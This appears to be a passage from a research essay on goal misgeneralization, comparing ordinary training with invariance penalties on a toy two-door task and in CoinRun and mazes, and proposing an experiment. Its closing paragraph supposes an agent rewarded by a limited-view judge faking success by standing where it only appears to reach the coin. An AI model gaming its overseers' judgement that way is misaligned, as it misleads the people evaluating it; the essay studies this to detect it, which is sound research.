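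Adding the environment does help IRM if the intended cue is equally reliable everywhere. Suppose the glint is always right 80% of the time, and the arrow is right 90% of the time in two environments and 10% in the third. IRM follows the glint however much data the third environment provides, but ERM follows the arrow if that environment provides less than 12.5% of the data, because the arrow is then still right more than 80% of the time overall.

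| Training environments | ERM at deployment | Full IRM at deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Glint 80% and 90%, arrow 80% in both | 85% | 10% |
| The same, plus one with the glint at 85% and the arrow at 10% | 85% | 50% |
| Glint always 80%, arrow 90%, 90% and 10%, with 5% of the data in the last | 10% | 80% |
| The same, with a third of the data in each | 80% | 80% |

IRM has an advantage only in the third row, where the intended cue is stable and the revealing examples are rare. The last row shows that a developer can get the same benefit from ERM by giving the rare environment more weight. In CoinRun, moving the coin in a small share of levels made a large difference without an invariance penalty.

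Adding a little variation to the training data is not always enough for ordinary training. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner, and then let its position vary within a region around that corner. The agent kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always there. An invariance penalty might help here if the developers treated different region sizes as separate environments, but nobody seems to have tried it.

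### Keeping several candidate goals

When two goals fit the training data equally well, a system can also keep both and look for evidence that separates them. A method called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) does this in CoinRun. After the ordinary training levels, it explores levels with randomly placed coins, without reward, and looks for different reward functions that fit the original data. It finds two, one for reaching the coin and one for going right.

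The agent can then pursue both goals, or show a person pictures of what each goal rewards and ask which is correct. The standard agent had a slightly higher success rate than a baseline agent that only moves and jumps to the right. Pursuing both goals doubled this margin, and asking one question more than quadrupled it. ACE doesn't need reward labels for the new levels, but it needs access to levels in which achieving one goal does not also achieve the other.

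The same idea would work in the two-door example. A developer could train one predictor on the glint and another on the arrow, instead of letting a penalty discard one of them. The predictors disagree 29% of the time in training and 78% of the time at deployment, and that increase would be a warning even if nobody knew where the coins were. The glint is right in 98% of the deployment disagreements, so checking a few of them would show which predictor is usually right.

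The system still has to think of the right alternatives, which is easier with two cues than with a goal as complicated as being helpful. It also has to recognize when to ask. Researchers who let agents ask for help in CoinRun and in the maze found that sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar inputs performed poorly. In a level with a misplaced coin, only the coin's position is unfamiliar. Agents did better with a simpler rule, which was to ask after working on a level for some time without finishing it.

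A more optimistic view is that any system able to do science would notice that its training is consistent with two goals, and would run a test or ask. This seems likely if the system is trying to find out what its designers intended. A system that already pursues the proxy might also notice the ambiguity, but would have no reason to resolve it in the designers' favour.

### An experiment that would test the argument

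The two-door example could become a game in which the agent has to cross a maze to reach the doors. In one version, only the arrow's reliability would differ between training environments, and in the other, only the glint's would. Each agent would then face test levels in which the arrow is usually wrong. The experiment would compare ordinary training, ordinary training with equal sampling from each environment, and an invariance method at several penalty weights. The researchers would have to choose the weights without using the test levels.

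For each test level, they would record whether the agent took the door with the glint, the door with the arrow, or neither. If the penalty makes agents rely on whichever cue stayed constant in training, it should reduce arrow-following in the first version and increase it in the second. If it mainly makes agents more competent on the test levels, fewer should get lost, and the ratio between the two doors should stay about the same. Changing the maze's colours and textures between environments would make this second effect easier to see.

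Some levels should also leave one door open so that the coin is visible, while the arrow points to the other door. An agent that wants coins and merely trusts the arrow too much would go to the visible coin, so an agent that still follows the arrow has learned a different goal.

Researchers could test the worry about approval by having a simulated judge with a limited view of the maze give the rewards, instead of the coin. The agent could then earn approval by reaching the coin or by standing where it only appears to have reached it. If the judge's viewpoint differed between environments, the researchers could measure whether the invariance penalty makes the agent fake success more often than ordinary training does.
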